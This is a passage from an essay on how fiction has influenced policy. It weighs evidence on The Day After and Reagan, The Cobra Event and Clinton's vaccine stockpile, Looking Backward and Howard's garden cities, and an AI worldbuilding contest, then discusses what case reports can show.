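The other film, *The Day After*, has a weaker record of influencing policy, despite its bigger reputation. It shows Kansas before and after a nuclear attack, and an estimated 100 million people watched it on 20 November 1983, according to Brunet and Fryers's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023). Reagan had already seen it by 10 October, when he called it "very effective" in his *Diary Entry* (1983) and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and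 to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

Reagan already believed both of those things. In April 1982 he had said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast. He planned to have the administration say that it "shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Three days after the broadcast, the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany on schedule, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks.

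David Craig, a media scholar, makes a much larger claim in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023). He says that, according to historians, the film led Reagan to "a whole reversal in his rhetoric, his tone, his policy". Craig's book, which the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Television* reviews, is subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*. Reagan did change his tone, and in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. But Craig also says that Reagan already disagreed with his military about whether a nuclear war was winnable, and that the film barely shifted public opinion because most people already favoured disarmament.

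On 18 November, the day he dismissed the film as propaganda, Reagan also sat through a briefing on the country's actual plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". In the same diary entry, he wrote that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. A NATO exercise had alarmed some of them earlier that month. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington, show that Reagan later considered the intelligence on this war scare and wondered whether the Soviets really were afraid of the United States. He wanted to meet them "face to face" to find out.

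The political scientist Beth Fischer, who also argues that Reagan reversed course, gives weight to the film, the briefing and the exercise together, which seems fairer than singling out the film. The film may have made the briefing harder to forget, but Reagan's diary doesn't show that it changed a decision. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, has denied the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the 1987 arms treaty.

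### Bill Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* (1997) describes an attack on New York with an engineered virus. In *Germs* (2001), the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad report that the novel alarmed President Clinton, who read it in early 1998 and asked officials whether such an attack was plausible. In April he met outside scientists to discuss biological weapons, and in May he announced that the country would stockpile medicines and vaccines for use after an attack. Congress funded a stockpile later that year.

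The order of events suggests that the novel had some influence, but the government had other reasons to act. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had tried to spread anthrax. Iraq admitted the same year that it had made biological weapons. In 1996 Congress voted to train emergency workers in American cities for chemical and biological attacks. Preston's novel probably increased the president's personal interest in a policy that was already growing. That interest may have helped the stockpile get its money faster, but nobody can separate the novel's influence from that of the real attacks.

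### Hopeful stories

No hopeful story seems to have led a president to sign an order fifteen months later, as *WarGames* did. One reason may be that officials can easily take a first step in response to a warning. Reagan only had to ask whether the film's plot was possible, and his own staff could answer within a week. A finance minister who admires the carbon coin would have to persuade a central bank, a parliament and several foreign governments before anything happened.

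Hopeful fiction has done better at starting movements. Readers of Bellamy's *Looking Backward* founded more than 150 clubs across the United States to promote the nationalised economy it describes, though most disappeared within a few years. Ebenezer Howard, an enthusiastic reader in London, helped to get the book published in Britain. In 1898 he proposed "garden cities", new towns with their own farmland and shared ownership of the land, and in 1903 he and his supporters began building one at Letchworth, north of London, where people still live. Howard also drew on other sources, including earlier land reformers, and rejected Bellamy's centralised state, but he credited the novel with prompting his work. Like Luebke, he took one idea from a utopian novel and founded an organisation to try it out.

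Organisations have also commissioned hopeful futures. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest on advanced AI with up to $100,000 in prizes. The rules set every entry in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AI that could match people at most mental work, and required a bright future with no major war or other global catastrophe along the way. Entrants wrote a year-by-year timeline from 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's life and answers to set questions, and added a piece of art, music or other media. More than 100 teams entered. In the winning entry, *Peace Through Prophecy*, prediction markets and other new ways of making decisions had helped institutions to handle AI safely. As in backcasting, entrants had to explain how the world got to 2045, but they did not have to say how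 likely any of it was. The institute later made a podcast about some of the entries. No government or AI company is known to have used an entry in a decision.

### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that fiction sometimes has practical effects, and it can also show how they happen. In the computer and glacier cases, a writer picked up an idea from specialists, and someone with the authority or money to act on it learned of it from the story. A novel may therefore be a good way for planners to get a neglected proposal in front of new people.

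Individual cases can't show how often fiction influences policy, because people write up the successes. Reagan watched more than 350 films at Camp David, and historians argue about the policy effects of very few of them. Similarly, suppose 2,000 officials (an invented figure) have read Robinson's novel and one of them changed a budget because of it. A journalist would write about that official and not the other 1,999. But some influence also goes unrecorded. KYUK's long report on the Alaskan camp doesn't mention the novel, so anyone who relied on that report alone would miss the connection.

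The quality of the evidence also varies with its date. Reagan wrote about *The Day After* in his diary within hours of watching it, before anyone knew how the Cold War would end, and he gave the film a smaller role than accounts written decades later do. The most convincing evidence for Robinson's novel would also be recorded at the time, such as the minutes of a meeting at which an official cites the book and then proposes something that was not in the previous draft.

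Harm is even harder to find in such records than success. An official who gets a good idea from a novel may gladly say so in an interview. But if a hospital manager finished *The Ministry for the Future* feeling that the world would cope, and so ordered less generator fuel, probably no one, including the manager, would trace the shortage back to the book.
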